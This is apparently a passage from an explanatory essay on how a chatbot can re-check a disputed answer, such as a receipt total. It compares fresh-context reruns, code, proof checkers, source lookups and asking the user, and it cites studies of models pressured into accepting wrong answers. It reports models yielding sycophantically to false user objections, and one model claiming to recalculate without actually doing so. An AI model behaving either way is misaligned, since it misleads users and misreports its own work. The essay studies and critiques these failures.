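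### Which check should the model use?

The simplest improvement is to work the problem again in a fresh context, without the first answer or the objection. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user press seven small open models to accept wrong answers on two sets of questions, then tested ways to restore their normal behavior. Asking the model to verify its answer in the same conversation worked in only 3 of the 14 combinations of model and question set, and having the user retract the claim worked in 2. Starting a fresh context worked in all 14.

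That last result was almost guaranteed, since Shnaidman used a fresh context to define normal behavior. The failure of the other methods is more informative because it shows that telling a model to disregard something in its context usually isn't enough. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11 cases, and could help when the model still needs details from the earlier messages. An assistant with a memory feature may also carry the old conversation into the new one. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests three systems that take notes from past chats and add them to later questions.

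A fresh context restores a model's normal behavior, including its normal mistakes. To find those, the chatbot needs a different kind of check.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run in a fresh context | Slips, and answers that the first answer or the objection had swayed | The same misreading of the photograph, and false beliefs from training |
| Different method, such as subtracting each receipt from the total | Errors peculiar to the first method | Misread figures or a misunderstood question |
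| Running code | Arithmetic slips | Wrong figures in the program, or a program for the wrong problem |
| Formal proof checker | Invalid steps in a proof | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |
| Looking up a source | False memories and misreadings | Errors in the source, or in how the model reads it |
| Asking the user for the disputed step | Misreadings, and different understandings of the question | Errors that the user shares |

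Matching answers from programs gave the strongest confirmation in Ma and Zhang's experiment. But if the chatbot types 17.45 into its program, the computer will add it correctly and print 92.60.

A proof checker such as Lean is stricter. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules, so it rejects a proof with a missing step, however convincing the proof sounds. But it checks the statement written in its formal language, not the question the user asked. Lean would accept a proof that 38.60, 17.45, 9.80 and 26.75 add up to 92.60. That sum is correct, but the second receipt is for 11.45, and Lean can't detect the error because it doesn't check the numbers against the receipts. The mismatch can also be subtle. Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a theorem that uses subtraction may not mean what its author intended.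 Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

Looking up a source can correct both the model's beliefs and its reading of the receipts. Ines's bank statement would show the payment of 11.45. In Shnaidman's experiment, adding trusted evidence raised accuracy from 37% to 93%, even though the misleading conversation stayed in the context. Shnaidman took that evidence from the answer key, so this is the most a lookup could achieve. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, false results from a lookup tool swayed models more than most other sources did. Most models were nearly as easy to sway when a user merely said that a tool had given the result.

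For the receipts, the easiest check is probably to ask the friend which figures he added. If he lists 11.45, the chatbot can look at that digit again or ask for a clearer photograph. His answer can also show whether they were solving the same problem, since they may have differed as the diners might have over the tip. The chatbot should still check what he says, because models easily accept specific but mistaken reasons. Asking won't help if he has misread the smudge in the same way, or if he says only that the total looks too high.

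### What should the model report if it can only re-run?

Sometimes the chatbot has no tools and the friend doesn't explain his objection. The chatbot adds the figures again and gets 92.60. It has done what it can to meet the duty to double-check, and now has to answer him.

On a conciliatory view, the model should set aside its own addition when judging how seriously to take the user's. If it would have expected the two of them to be equally reliable in a disagreement like this, it should start from even odds and count only the evidence from the re-run. Its confidence in its total is then 86% if its errors are mostly slips and 60% if they are mostly systematic, and lower if the challenge influenced the second attempt. It should still report 92.60 as the likelier total, but tell the user that the question isn't settled and that it may have misread a receipt.

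A steadfast philosopher would answer that the chatbot has the figures as well as two opinions about them. If the figures add up to 92.60, that is still a strong reason to believe the total, and the friend's unexplained disagreement doesn't show an error in the addition. The chatbot can also show him its working. On this view, it should state 92.60 with confidence and change its mind when someone finds an error. Otherwise, users with false beliefs could make it less confident in any correct answer just by objecting.

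The last worry is unfair to the conciliatory view, which requires a large loss of confidence only when the user is about as reliable as the model. Most objections are much weaker evidence than an objection from such a user. A conciliatory chatbot would lose very little confidence if a user who had not done the sum asked whether it was sure.

The conciliatory case is stronger when the user is knowledgeable, like the friend. In Careful Checking, a diner can keep her answer partly because she knows that she was sincere and paying attention. A chatbot has much less of this personal information. Haiku 4.5 wrote that it was recalculating, but its reply contained no calculation. A model that had misread the receipt would defend 92.60 in the same words as one that had read it correctly. The steadfast advice to show the working is still good, because it gives the friend a chance to notice the 17.45.

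The chatbot should also be wary of describing its confidence in words. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that the confidence a model states reflects how committed it is to an answer, while the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers better indicate whether it's right. It would be more useful to tell the friend that it added the same four figures twice, got the same total, and has not checked the figures against anything else.

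If the chatbot keeps its answer, it should say so plainly. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people read a model's reply to a false statement and rated how accurate the statement was. Among English speakers, 47% of ratings correctly marked it as inaccurate after an explicit refutation, but only 29% did so after an indirect one. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that combined agreement with indirect disagreement significantly changed beliefs. If the chatbot switches to 86.60, it should point to the mistake it found in its first addition. If it can't find one, it should tell the friend that it has two different totals and doesn't know which is right.
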